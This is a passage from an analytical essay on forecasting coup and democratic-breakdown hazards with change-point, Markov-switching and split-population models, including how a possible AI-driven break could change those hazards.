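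| Hazard of democratic breakdown | None detected | Assumed (1989) | Treisman |
| Causes of civil war | None detected | Every year tested | Luo and Choi |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods, but it is quite possible for a shock to change what plotters do with power and leave the hazard of democratic breakdown almost unchanged.

### A break in a democracy's age

Svolik looked for a break at a certain age of a democracy, regardless of the calendar year. Political scientists have long argued about when a democracy is "consolidated", meaning safe from a return to dictatorship. Nobody can observe consolidation directly, so he inferred it from survival, treating a democracy as consolidated from the age when its risk of breakdown falls by a large amount and stays low. He estimated the risks of coups and incumbent takeovers separately and found such a fall only for coups. The two risks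 also had different predictors.

A break at a given age affects democracies in different years, depending on when they were founded. If democracies become safer at age 20, one founded in 1950 would become safer in 1970 and one founded in 1990 would become safer in 2010. A calendar break in 2000 would affect both in the same year, at ages 50 and 10.

In a worldwide total, the effect of democracies' age is easy to confuse with a break at a particular date, because new democracies tend to arrive in waves. Suppose 40 democracies were founded in 1990, each with a coup hazard of 3% a year that falls to 0.5% at the age of 20. About 22 of them would still be democracies in 2010, and the expected number of coups against them would then drop from about 0.7 a year to 0.1. An analyst who looked only at the total would find a sharp break in 2010 and might look for its cause in that year's events. Including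 each democracy's age in the model avoids this mistake.

Old democracies could also be safer because the weak ones have already failed. Suppose that half of all new democracies have a constant annual hazard of 5% and the other half a constant annual hazard of 0.5%. The average hazard starts at 2.75%. After 20 years, most of the weak democracies have failed, and the average among the survivors is 1.8%, even though no country has become safer. Svolik's earlier article, *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008), addresses this problem by separating democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that have survived only because of favorable circumstances.

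The distinction matters for AI because a country that had only been lucky so far would be exposed to any new danger, however old its democracy. If older democracies really have become safe from coups, a few coups against them would be strong evidence that something had changed. A few takeovers would not be, because older democracies were never safe from them.

### The coups since 2020

The recent coups in Africa offer a current test of these methods. The IMF counted 15 attempts between 2020 and early September 2023, which could have occurred by chance even if the rate had stayed at the three a year seen in 2010–19. The change-point statistic for a break at the start of 2020 is only 0.9, far below the 3.84 needed for statistical significance even for a date chosen in advance. For the fall from 12 attempts a year in the 1960s to three in 2010–19, the same statistic is 58.

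Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the rate since 2020 is wide, from 2.3 to 6.7 attempts a year, so the worldwide hazard could have fallen slightly or more than doubled. It almost certainly did not return to the 1960s level of 12 attempts a year, which would have produced nearly 80 attempts between the beginning of 2020 and July 2026. In that month, the Council on Foreign Relations gave a total of more than 490 attempts since 1950, only about 35 more than Powell and Thyne's original count, which stopped at 2010. Later revisions to the list could account for some of the difference, but not for anything close to 80 missing attempts.

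The case for a regional break is stronger, since 14 of the 15 attempts were in sub-Saharan Africa. Its strength depends on the region's earlier share of attempts. If half of the attempts in 2010–19 took place there, the statistic for a break in the region in 2020 would be 6.0. If 70% did, it would be 2.8. Only the first figure would pass the test for a date and region chosen in advance. But analysts became interested in this region and these years because there had been so many coups, so the threshold should be higher.

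The attempts may also have been a cluster in which earlier coups made later ones more likely. Niger is an example. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours in the capital, Niamey, before the defence ministry said it had regained control. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), by Salah Ben Hammou, who studies military coups, describes a feedback loop. General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew an elected president in 2023 and blamed him for failing to defeat jihadist insurgents, but the insurgency then got worse. Junior officers and frontline soldiers suffered most and had little say in how the war was fought, and some of them seem to have turned on Tchiani.

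Ben Hammou sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso. If he is right, the region's hazard is high because of its long insurgencies and recent coups, and an old model that included both predictors might have forecast the trouble reasonably well. The attempt in Niger is by itself weak evidence about the worldwide hazard, because at three attempts a year, one should happen somewhere every four months on average.

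A different explanation is demographic. Cincotta (2023), in *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d’État*, finds that successful coups are disproportionately likely in countries with a median age of 25.5 or less. This agrees with the IMF model, in which a small share of elderly people was one of the strongest predictors. Age structure helps explain why the coups were in sub-Saharan Africa, but it changes too slowly to explain why they came after 2020.

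The change Goemans and Marinov found may now be reversing. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that American pressure has become less effective because governments can turn to China and Russia for money and security. In the plotter's decision model, this would raise r, the chance of staying in power without elections, and coups would become more frequent and less likely to lead to elections. Niger fits this pattern so far, since Tchiani has dissolved the political parties and extended military rule until at least 2030, seven years after his coup. One country is very little evidence. The share of coups that lead to elections within five years is easy to track, and it could show a change before the number of attempts does.

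AI plays almost no part in these explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions it as a way to improve and spread propaganda and false information during a crisis. That might help plotters or governments, but it is very different from replacing soldiers. Insurgency, discontent in the ranks and foreign patrons were all familiar causes of coups in the 1960s.

### How often hazards shift, and why

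Djuve and colleagues found four breaks in 228 years for all regime breakdowns, or one every 57 years, and two for coups, or one every 114. If breaks arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any given decade is about 16% for all breakdowns and 8% for coups. These figures are very uncertain. With only two breaks, the 95% interval for coups runs from about 1% to 27%. One of the two breaks made coups rarer, so the estimated chance of a break that makes them more common is below 8%.

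Small and local breaks are probably more frequent. A change-point model fitted to worldwide totals will miss a change that affects one region, or two changes in different regions that cancel out. Hermansen and colleagues found different break dates in different regions even though they examined only one relation. Published studies may also overstate how often breaks occur, since finding a break makes a more interesting article than finding nothing.

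When breaks occur, the level of the hazard seems to change much more than the effects of predictors. Coup attempts fell by three-quarters between the 1960s and the 2010s, while the effect of income on regime breakdown has been fairly stable. Djuve and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income lowers the odds of breakdown by about 16% in data from 1946 to 2013, and by 12% when they extend the data back to 1789. The longer period includes the spread of railways, the telegraph, radio and aircraft. The similarity of the two estimates is some of the best evidence that the effects of predictors can survive large technological changes, although an average over two centuries could hide changes within that period.

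Income began to matter more for democracy in 1944 and 1989 because outside powers stopped imposing dictatorships on rich and poor countries alike. These are the clearest breaks in the effect of income, and they went in the opposite direction to the one people fear from AI. The effect can change, but the historical record contains no good example of income ceasing to protect democracy.

Researchers generally attribute the breaks they find to wars, the end of empires and the rise or fall of great powers. These explanations are reasonable, but researchers chose them after finding the dates, and many dates fall near a major event by chance. If major events occur at random, once every five years on average, 63% of dates will have one within two and a half years. The foreign-aid evidence is stronger because Goemans and Marinov specified which countries should change most and found that those countries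 did.

None of these studies attributes a break to a new technology. This is only weak evidence that technology has no effect on political hazards, because change-point models are worse at finding gradual breaks than abrupt ones. Hermansen and colleagues expect the spread of new technologies to produce gradual breaks and events like the Soviet collapse to produce abrupt ones.

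## How Markov-switching models track hidden states of risk

In most change-point models, the process never returns to a rate it has left, but political hazards sometimes return to earlier levels. For example, Western pressure for elections made coups less rewarding after 1990, and if that pressure is now fading, some of the earlier coup risk may come back.

Economists have the same problem with recessions, which end and then recur. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated the growth rate of output as depending on a hidden state that follows a Markov process, meaning that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. He fitted the model to postwar American data and found recurring shifts between growth and decline. Hamilton suggested using these shifts to define recessions objectively, and estimated that a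 typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%.

The same model works for coups if each hidden state has a coup rate instead of a growth rate. Take an illustrative region with a calm state, in which it averages one coup a year, and a dangerous state, in which it averages three. A transition matrix gives the probability of each state next year:

| State this year | Calm next year | Dangerous next year |
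|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Since the chance of leaving either state is 0.05 each year, the average stay is 1/0.05, or 20 years. In the long run the region spends half its time in each state and averages two coups a year, the same rate a constant-hazard model would estimate from a long enough record.

### Working the filter by hand

Nobody can see which state the region is in. Hamilton's filter keeps a running probability p of the dangerous state and revises it every year, by predicting, observing and updating. The prediction allows for a possible switch since last year:

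p′ = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

The researcher then observes the year's number of coups, n, and updates the prediction with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. Under the Poisson distribution, that ratio is

(3ⁿe⁻³) / (1ⁿe⁻¹) = 3ⁿe⁻²

Suppose the dangerous state starts with a probability of 10%. Its predicted probability for the next year is 0.095 + 0.045, or 14%. Four coups then occur that year. The probability of four coups is 16.8% in the dangerous state and 1.5% in the calm one, a ratio of about 11. The odds of being in the dangerous state therefore rise from 0.16 (0.14/0.86) to 1.78, a probability of 64%.

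The predicted probability of the dangerous state for the following year is 0.95 × 64% + 0.05 × 36%, or 63%. There is one coup that year. The likelihood ratio is 0.41, so the odds fall from 1.68 to 0.68 and the probability of the dangerous state falls to 41%.

The first year could have gone differently:

| Coups in the first year | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the dangerous state |
|---|---|---|
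| 0 | 0.14 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 37% |
| 4 | 11 | 64% |
| 5 | 33 | 84% |

A year with two coups gives almost no evidence about which state the region is in, because two coups are about as likely in either state. Even after a year with four coups, twice the long-run average, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the region is in the calm state.

The same probabilities also give a forecast. The model implies about 26 coups over the next decade if the region is certainly in the dangerous state now, and about 14 if it is certainly calm. The constant-hazard forecast is 20 in both cases. Knowing the current state helps less further into the future. Thirty years ahead, all three forecasts are within 0.05 of two coups a year, so at long horizons a Markov-switching model with fixed transition probabilities is nearly a constant-hazard model.

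### Hindsight and estimation

Data from later years also change the estimates for earlier ones, a revision statisticians call smoothing. After the first year, the probability that the region was in the dangerous state that year was 64%. The single coup in the second year lowers that probability to 44%, because dangerous states tend to last and the region was apparently not in one in the second year. A chart of smoothed probabilities can make a past shift look obvious even when the filtered probabilities, which use only the data available at the time, would have left it in doubt.

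So far the example has assumed that the rates and transition probabilities are known, but in practice the researcher has to estimate them, using the filter. At each update, the filter produces the probability of that year's count given all the earlier ones (3.7% for the four coups above). The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole series, and a computer searches for the parameters that maximize it. Without the filter, the computer would have to add up every possible sequence of states, and 77 years of data have more than 10²³ of them. The likelihood can have several peaks, so a careful researcher starts the search from many points.

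The transition probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. With a 0.05 probability of switching each year, a region would switch about four times between 1950 and 2026. Even if a researcher knew exactly when those switches happened, the 95% interval for the average time spent in a state would run from about seven years to about 70. In practice, researchers must infer the switches from noisy counts, which adds further uncertainty.

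### Letting AI change the transition probabilities

Hamilton kept the transition probabilities constant. EViews' *User’s Guide*, the manual of an econometrics program, traces the main alternative to Diebold, Lee and Weinbach and to Filardo, who in 1994 let the probabilities depend on predictors through a logit equation. If q is the probability of moving from the calm state to the dangerous one, then

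log[q/(1 − q)] = a + cz

where z is a predictor, such as the number of neighbouring countries with a recent coup, and c is the strength of its effect. A second equation of the same kind can govern the move back.

A forecaster could use a measure of AI for z, such as the share of an army's work that machines do. With illustrative values of −2.94 for a and 2 for c, q is 5% a year when there is no automation, as before. It rises to about 13% when machines do half the work and to 28% when they do all of it. The average wait before a calm country becomes dangerous falls from 20 years to eight and then to less than four.

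The claim is that AI makes countries more likely to enter an existing kind of danger, perhaps because officers who expect to lose their jobs to machines become restless. The coup rate within each hidden state stays the same. If AI also made the danger last longer, it would have to appear in the second equation too.

Measures of AI capability are poor candidates for z. The best available AI systems are much the same for every country in a given year, so the forecaster could not separate the effect of capability from the effects of other worldwide changes at the time. Capability also rose steeply during the years when coups became more frequent in the Sahel. If capability were the only predictor, the forecaster might therefore attribute those coups to AI, even though long insurgencies and discontented soldiers explain them better.

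Deployment is a better measure because it differs between countries, so a forecaster can compare countries that automated early with similar ones that did not. The comparison could still mislead if rulers who fear a coup are the quickest to replace their soldiers. Armies have barely automated so far, so the data contain almost no information about c, and for now a forecaster would have to assume its value.

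### Safe countries and at-risk countries

Split-population models are a related family that assigns each country to a hidden group instead of a hidden state that changes over time. Countries in the safe group have essentially no risk of the event, while those in the at-risk group have a hazard like the ones described earlier.

Survival shifts the probabilities much as a quiet year does in Hamilton's filter. Suppose that half of all new democracies are at risk, with a hazard of 5% a year, and the other half are safe. The probability that a democracy is at risk, given that it has survived t years, is

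0.5e^(−0.05t) / (0.5e^(−0.05t) + 0.5)

This figure falls from 27% after 20 years to 8% after 50. The average hazard falls with it, as in the earlier example of weak and strong democracies.

Svolik used such a model in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* and concluded that many existing democracies were safe. He found that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk to democracies in their early years and overestimated it in later ones. He also found that a democracy's economic development, its type of executive and the type of dictatorship that preceded it affected whether it became safe, but not how soon it would collapse if it was at risk. Only recessions were associated with the timing of collapse.

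If Svolik is right that income protects a rich democracy by putting it in the safe group, losing that protection would expose the country to the full hazard of the at-risk group at once. In the example, its risk would jump from about zero to 5% a year, a more abrupt change than an ordinary regression suggests.

Beger, Dorff and Ward applied the method to forecasting in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*. They wanted to predict when a leader would gain or lose power outside a country's rules. Coups made up 35% of these cases and mass protests 38%, with rebellions accounting for most of the rest. Their data had 45 such changes in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014, and they made a prediction for every country in every month. Each prediction multiplies two numbers:

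hazard = probability of being at risk × hazard if at risk

Slow-moving predictors such as income determine the first number, the probability that a country is at risk, and faster ones such as protests determine the second. In one model, Thailand's probability of being at risk stays at 100% throughout, so only the second number changes its forecast. Countries can change groups in this version if their income or level of repression changes enough.

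Beger, Dorff and Ward built seven models around different themes, such as protest and inflation, and averaged their predictions, weighting each model by its past accuracy and how distinctive its predictions were. The model of contagion from neighbouring countries received 68% of the weight and the model of internal conflict 29%. They tested the average on 23 months of data that they had not used to build it. The AUC was 0.839 for monthly predictions and 0.959 when they combined the months into years. Only eight country-months in the test had an irregular leadership change, so the monthly figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.17.

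A model with a high AUC can still miss many events. At the warning threshold that Beger, Dorff and Ward chose, the model caught only about a quarter of the irregular changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of such a change.

The published forecast covered April to September 2014. Ukraine had the highest estimated risk, at 28%, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19%, Yemen at 10%, Egypt at 7% and Thailand at 6%. The Thai army seized power that May. This was a modest success, because the model ranked Thailand fifth out of well over a hundred countries, though a 6% forecast still implies that a coup probably won't happen.

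The estimates of which countries were at risk were much less reliable than the forecasts. In four of the seven models, no predictor of group membership was statistically significant. Beger, Dorff and Ward point out that significance is a poor guide to predictive power. But 45 events appear to be too few to establish why some countries are safe, and a forecaster would need to know that to judge whether AI could make them unsafe.

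### Hidden states in other political data

Park (2010), in *Structural Change in U.S. Presidents' Use of Force*, studied yearly counts of American military action abroad from 1890 to 1995. He fitted a Poisson regression whose coefficients could change at unknown dates, and he also estimated the number of changes. After allowing for the Depression and the two world wars, he found that the relation between domestic conditions and the use of force shifted fundamentally in the 1940s. This is encouraging for coup forecasters because they work with similar counts, and because AI might also change the effects of predictors. However, Park used the one-way version of the model, which rules out a return to the pre-war pattern by assumption.

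Standard panel methods give each country its own constant to represent whatever the data leave out about it, such as the habits of its officer corps, and assume that this constant never changes. Park's later paper, *A Unified Method for Dynamic and Cross‐Sectional Heterogeneity* (2012), proposed a test of that assumption and models in which these unmeasured differences can shift when a hidden state does. A change in whether soldiers can refuse orders is the sort of thing the data would miss, so the idea suits the problem of AI well. However, Park applied it to income inequality and trade, which can be measured every year. A country with one coup in 60 years provides far less information about its hidden state.

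*Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time* (Braha, 2023) is probably the broadest political application. Braha combined newspaper reports of riots, strikes, purges, assassinations, revolutions and similar events into a yearly score for each of 170 countries from 1946 to 2017, and fitted a separate hidden Markov model to each country. A model with two hidden states fitted best in 81 countries, and one with three states fitted best in five. A single state was enough for 64 countries.

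Spain's high-unrest state has a 94% chance of continuing each year and its low-unrest state an 87% chance, so they last about 17 and eight years on average. Braha uses Spain to warn against overinterpreting a spike. A score of 8.76 is only two standard deviations above the low state's average, so it could be a random fluctuation. It could also mark a move to the high state. If Spain was certainly in the low state the year before, Hamilton's filter gives a 62% probability of such a move, because scores near 8.76 are about 11 times as likely in the high state.

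In hindsight, the model separates spikes from lasting changes fairly sensibly. It places Egypt's peaks of political violence in 1954, 1986, 1992 and 1993 within a low-unrest state that lasted until the uprising that began in late 2010. It also places Iran's 2009 election protests within a low-unrest state that lasted from 1982 to 2015. But Braha identified these states using the whole series, including the years after each event, and did not test how well the model forecasts unrest.

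Randahl and Vegelius (2024) entered a forecasting competition with a model that has no hidden states, described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*. They argue that hidden Markov models need a lot of data, and that researchers who know a subject well can do better by defining the states themselves. Their four states are peace, escalation, war and de-escalation, and a country's state depends on whether it had battle deaths this month and last month. They used a random forest to predict moves between states from political, economic and other data.

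In a trial covering 2018–2023, the model came second of 20 on one of the three accuracy measures and first on another. It was one of only two entries to beat all four of the organizers' simple benchmarks on every measure. On the measure where it came second, its error was only 7% lower than that of a benchmark based solely on the previous 12 months. In an earlier competition, Randahl and Vegelius had found that defining the states themselves worked better than having the model infer them. Coups are much rarer than months with battle deaths, so the case for simple, observed states is if anything stronger for coups. A forecaster might separate countries that had a coup in the past five years from the rest.

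Political regimes are another kind of state that researchers can observe. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, used data for 1800–2018 to estimate the probabilities of moving between types of political regime, and then calculated the long-run share of each type if those probabilities stayed constant. About 46% of countries would end up as full democracies, but autocracies would first become more common for half a century. The characteristic lifetime was 244 years for democracies and 69 for autocracies. The estimate for democracies is longer than the period the data cover, so it relies heavily on the assumption that transition probabilities stay constant.

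### Recurring states and one-way change

Setting the probability of return to zero turns a Markov-switching model into Chib's version of a change-point model. In the illustrative region, this means that the dangerous state, once entered, lasts for ever. Suppose that the region is certainly in that state now. The forecasts are then:

| Illustrative forecast | Coups in the next ten years | Coups per year, 30 years ahead |
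|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 20 | 2.0 |
| Markov-switching, can return | 26 | 2.0 |
| One-way change | 30 | 3.0 |

A record with only one switch is weak evidence about which of the last two rows is right. Each further year in the dangerous state has a probability of 1 if the change is one-way and 0.95 if it can reverse. After 20 years without a return, the likelihood ratio in favour of one-way change is only 1/0.95²⁰, or 2.8. The ratio takes 45 years to reach 10, even if the region's state is always known.

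Breakdown risk sometimes appears to return to an earlier level. Regime breakdowns, for instance, were rare in 1881–1913 and again after 1995. The change-point model that Djuve and colleagues used treats these as separate periods, but a model with two alternating states could also fit the pattern. A researcher could then pool data from both periods to estimate the breakdown hazard in the low-risk state. Pooling would be a mistake if breakdowns were rare for different reasons in each period, and a world of colonial empires has little in common with the world since 1995.

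It isn't obvious whether AI would change coup risk permanently. Even if the technology is here to stay, its effect on coups could reverse, for example if governments divided control of military AI after a few frightening attempts. A forecaster can allow for both possibilities by letting the calm and dangerous states alternate, as they do now, and adding a third state that the process never leaves. With an illustrative 2% chance of entering the third state each year, the chance of entering it within a decade would be about 18%.

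### States that the model has never seen

Past data cannot supply the 2% in that example or the hazard in the third state. A Markov-switching model learns its states from the historical record, so any change it forecasts is a return to conditions that have already occurred. This seriously limits its use for forecasting the effects of AI, even if the transition probabilities can vary. In the illustrative region, the model cannot forecast more than three coups a year, however much AI raises the probability of the high-risk state.

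Suppose AI raises the true rate to ten coups a year. After the first year with ten coups, the filter puts the probability of the dangerous state above 99.9%, and the forecast for the next year is 2.9. After ten such years, the forecast is still 2.9 unless the researcher re-estimates the model. Because the two states' probabilities must add up to 100%, they show which state fits better but not whether either fits well. The researcher can check the fit by calculating how likely the observed counts are under the model. At three coups a year, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 900, so two such years in a row would be a strong reason to add a state.

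Some models add states automatically. *Markov Switching* (2020), a review of the field, describes versions that allow an unlimited number of states, and Blackwell's model in *Game changers* (2018) also allows this. But until events occur in a new state, its estimated hazard comes entirely from the prior.

Split-population models have a version of the same problem. Beger, Dorff and Ward coded a country as at risk only if its current stretch without an irregular change eventually ended in one, and they acknowledged that some countries they coded as safe might later turn out to be at risk. If AI made coups possible in rich democracies, these countries would keep their near-zero forecasts until some of them had coups. Signs of trouble in the meantime would barely raise the forecasts, because the model multiplies each country's hazard by its probability of being at risk, which would still be close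 to zero.

A rate of ten coups a year would at least be easy to notice. A new danger that produced three a year, like the old one, would be harder to recognize. The filter would correctly identify the dangerous state, but the model would forecast a gradual recovery because past dangerous periods ended. They ended partly because juntas lost the support of their own soldiers or needed foreign money. A ruler with an automated army might face neither problem, and in that case the recovery would never come. Even so, the forecast would be only about four coups too low over the first ten years.

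## Forecasting across a break that has not yet been observed

A Markov-switching model can only forecast hidden states that appear in its data, so it cannot estimate the hazard in a world with transformative AI. Researchers can estimate the date of a past break and the rates on either side of it, but they have no data from after a break that has not yet happened. The forecaster therefore has to specify when the break will come, what the hazard will be afterwards, and whether it will jump to its new level or reach it gradually over several years.

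The timing, abruptness and size of the break can each change the forecast a great deal. In an illustrative country, the hazard of democratic breakdown starts at 0.2% a year. If it jumps to 2% after one year, the ten-year risk is 17%. If it jumps to 2% after nine years, the risk is 3.7%, and if it climbs steadily to 2% over the decade, the risk is 10%. If it jumps to 4% after one year, the risk is 30%.

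### What past breaks can teach

Economists can estimate these inputs from history. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) extends Chib's change-point model, in which a process moves through a series of hidden states and never returns to an earlier one. Chib's model stops at the last state in the data, so the paper adds new states that the process can enter during the forecast period. Their parameters come from a distribution fitted to the states in the data.

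Suppose a region has passed through three hidden states, with coup hazards of 1%, 2% and 4% a year. The forecaster treats the logs of these hazards as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its mean and spread. She then simulates the next break thousands of times. In each simulation, she draws a date for the break, based on how long earlier states lasted, draws the new hazard from the fitted distribution, and calculates the risk of a coup. Her forecast is the average of these risks. If the old hazards were similar, the distribution will be narrow and the new hazard will probably be similar too.

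With only three past states, a forecaster can barely estimate the spread. A forecaster who knew the mean and spread exactly would expect 95% of new hazards to fall between 0.5% and 7.8%, and would put the chance of one above 20% at less than 1 in 2,000. Uncertainty about both widens the range to between 0.06% and 63%, and raises that chance to about 5%. With seven past states and the same spread, the range would be 0.3% to 12%. The forecast of an extreme outcome therefore depends heavily on the number of past breaks, and Djuve and colleagues found only two for coups.

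In a 2004 working version of the paper, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the US Treasury bill rate. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997 and forecast the next five years. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, probably because of another break. The root-mean-square error of their forecasts was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole past and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. However, all the forecasts started from December 1997, so they amount to one test, in a period when a break probably did occur. Allowing for breaks would have helped less in a period without one.

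The method assumes that the next state comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is doubtful for AI. Decolonization and the end of the Cold War changed politics enormously, but coup plotters still needed soldiers after each. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that AI differs from mills and printing presses because it could automate many kinds of labour at once. A distribution fitted to past states describes how much coup risk varies when armies are made up of people, so it could be badly wrong if machines replace soldiers.

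Past breaks are also a poor guide to the date of the next one. Two breaks in 228 years imply a chance of about 0.9% a year, which is reasonable for wars and collapsing empires but doesn't take AI into account. Pesaran and colleagues suggest that the chance of a break could depend on outside factors, such as oil shocks. A forecaster could use AI progress as one of these factors, but it would help predict only the date. They also mention a rival approach, by Maheu and Gordon, in which the researcher chooses the distribution of post-break parameters by judgment, which is probably the only option for AI.

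### The probability of surviving a possible break

If the break arrives at a constant rate δ per year and permanently changes the hazard from λ₀ to λ₁, a democracy can survive T years in two ways.

The probability that no break happens by time T is exp(−δT), and the democracy then survives to T with probability exp(−λ₀T). The probability of both is exp(−(λ₀ + δ)T).

Or the break may come after s years. The democracy then has to survive s years at the old hazard and T − s years at the new one, which it does with probability exp(−λ₀s − λ₁(T − s)). The probability density of a break at exactly that time is δ·exp(−δs). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible s from 0 to T gives the second term of the formula:

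S(T) = exp(−(λ₀ + δ)T) + δ·exp(−λ₁T) × [1 − exp(−(δ + λ₀ − λ₁)T)] / (δ + λ₀ − λ₁)

(If λ₁ happens to equal δ + λ₀, the second term is simply δT·exp(−λ₁T).) The risk of breakdown is 1 − S(T).

With λ₀ = 0.002, λ₁ = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and T = 10, the first term is 0.361 and the second is 0.559. The democracy therefore survives with a probability of 0.919, and the ten-year risk is 8.1%, compared with 2.0% under a constant hazard of 0.002. All four values are illustrative, though 0.002 lies within the range of Treisman's estimates for the United States.

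A rough calculation explains the difference. The break has a 63% chance of arriving within the decade, but it often arrives late, so on average only 3.7 of the ten years follow it. Ten years at 0.2% a year plus 3.7 years at an extra 1.8% a year add up to 8.6%, slightly above the exact answer because the sum ignores that a democracy can break down only once.

The same formula covers a break that makes democracy safer. With δ still at 0.1, the risks are as follows.

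| Illustrative horizon | Constant hazard of 0.2% | Break raises it to 2% | Break lowers it to 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20% | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| 30 years | 5.8% | 34% | 2.3% |

Allowing for a break hardly changes next year's forecast. The extra risk from a possible break grows at first with the square of the horizon, because a longer period makes a break more likely and leaves more time for its effects.

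In the table, a tenfold rise in the hazard adds about six percentage points to the ten-year risk, while a tenfold fall removes less than one. Even if the break eliminated the hazard, the ten-year risk would still be about 1.3% because of the years before the break. A forecaster who does not know whether AI will raise or lower the hazard therefore cannot assume that the two possibilities cancel out. If a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall are equally likely, the ten-year risk is 4.7%, more than twice the risk under a constant hazard.

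Near-term risk is considerably lower if the hazard climbs gradually after the break instead of jumping at once. If the hazard takes ten years to rise from 0.2% to 2%, the ten-year risk is 4.2% instead of 8.1%. Over 30 years the difference is proportionally much smaller, at 29% against 34%. Armies replace equipment slowly, so a gradual climb may be the better assumption for the next decade, except where a single software update could change whose orders the machines follow.

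### AI forecasts as a source for δ

One could try to estimate δ from the many forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Some of the most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

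That leaves a little under 14 months, so at a constant rate, δ would be between about 0.4 and 0.9 a year. In the worked example, the ten-year risk would then be between 14% and 16%. The exact value of δ makes little difference in this range because the break would nearly always come early in the decade, and the hazard after the break would matter far more.

Such forecasts are not very stable. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive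 version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Anyone who had taken δ from the August forecast would have had to recalculate it within three months.

The November forecast could be wrong in the other direction. It relies most on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, although Lifland and colleagues strongly urge companies and governments to do so. δ therefore depends partly on a policy decision that nobody has made yet.

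Even so, forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon should be taken seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders overestimated it slightly. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and it covers only AI capabilities, which are just the first thing that has to change before coups become easier.

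Forecasts can give very different dates for milestones that sound alike. In an older survey cited by 80,000 Hours, top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047 and all human occupations by 2116. Counted from the end of 2026, those dates imply constant hazard rates of 3.3% and 0.8% a year. Occupations consist of tasks, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Progress in 2026 makes both dates look late, but the gap is still a good reason to check exactly which event an AI forecast is about.

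### From capability to political effect

A laboratory could build an AI system that can command an army years before any army uses one. The political effect might take longer still, because somebody has to want power and see an opportunity. For δ, the forecaster needs the date when the hazard changes, which may be much later than when the technology works.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, described a fast version of this sequence in a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. AI might take over AI research within three years, a few people might control superintelligent AI a year after that, and political capture or robot soldiers could follow a year later. He would not rule this out, but he noted that AI was much better at coding than at controlling robots, and many of his scenarios need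 machines that can match soldiers on the ground.

A forecaster can add this delay to the model as a second stage. Suppose that capable AI arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the average wait is two years, and that armies then take another eight years on average to deploy it. Only deployment changes the hazard, so the ten-year risk in the worked example is about 7%. Treating the arrival of capable AI as the break would give 15%.

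Davidson thinks governments could already use the AI of 2025 for a lot of surveillance and censorship, and that this could significantly worsen democratic backsliding without any robot army. Incumbent takeovers might therefore become more common years before coups do. A single δ for all democratic breakdowns would hide this difference in timing, so it makes sense to forecast coups and incumbent takeovers separately, each with its own break date and pair of hazards.

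The formula assumes a constant rate only for convenience. A forecaster who expects the break to come mostly between 2030 and 2035, for instance, can replace δ·exp(−δs) with a distribution concentrated in those years and add up the results in the same way.

### How high the hazard might go

It is harder to find a source for λ₁, the hazard after the break. Arguments about AI and power often suggest a direction of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated armies could make coups more likely, but also that non-democratic regimes could become more stable. The hazard might then rise in democracies and fall in dictatorships, in which case a worldwide λ₁ would average the two changes.

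The formula requires the size of the change in the hazard as well as its direction. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks each danger into factors, such as the rate of attempts and their chance of success, and assesses how conflicts outside the great powers would affect those factors. Its probabilities express confidence in the direction a factor moves, not in how far it moves. If a forecaster knows only that the hazard is "highly likely" to rise from 0.2%, λ₁ could still be 0.3% or 30%.

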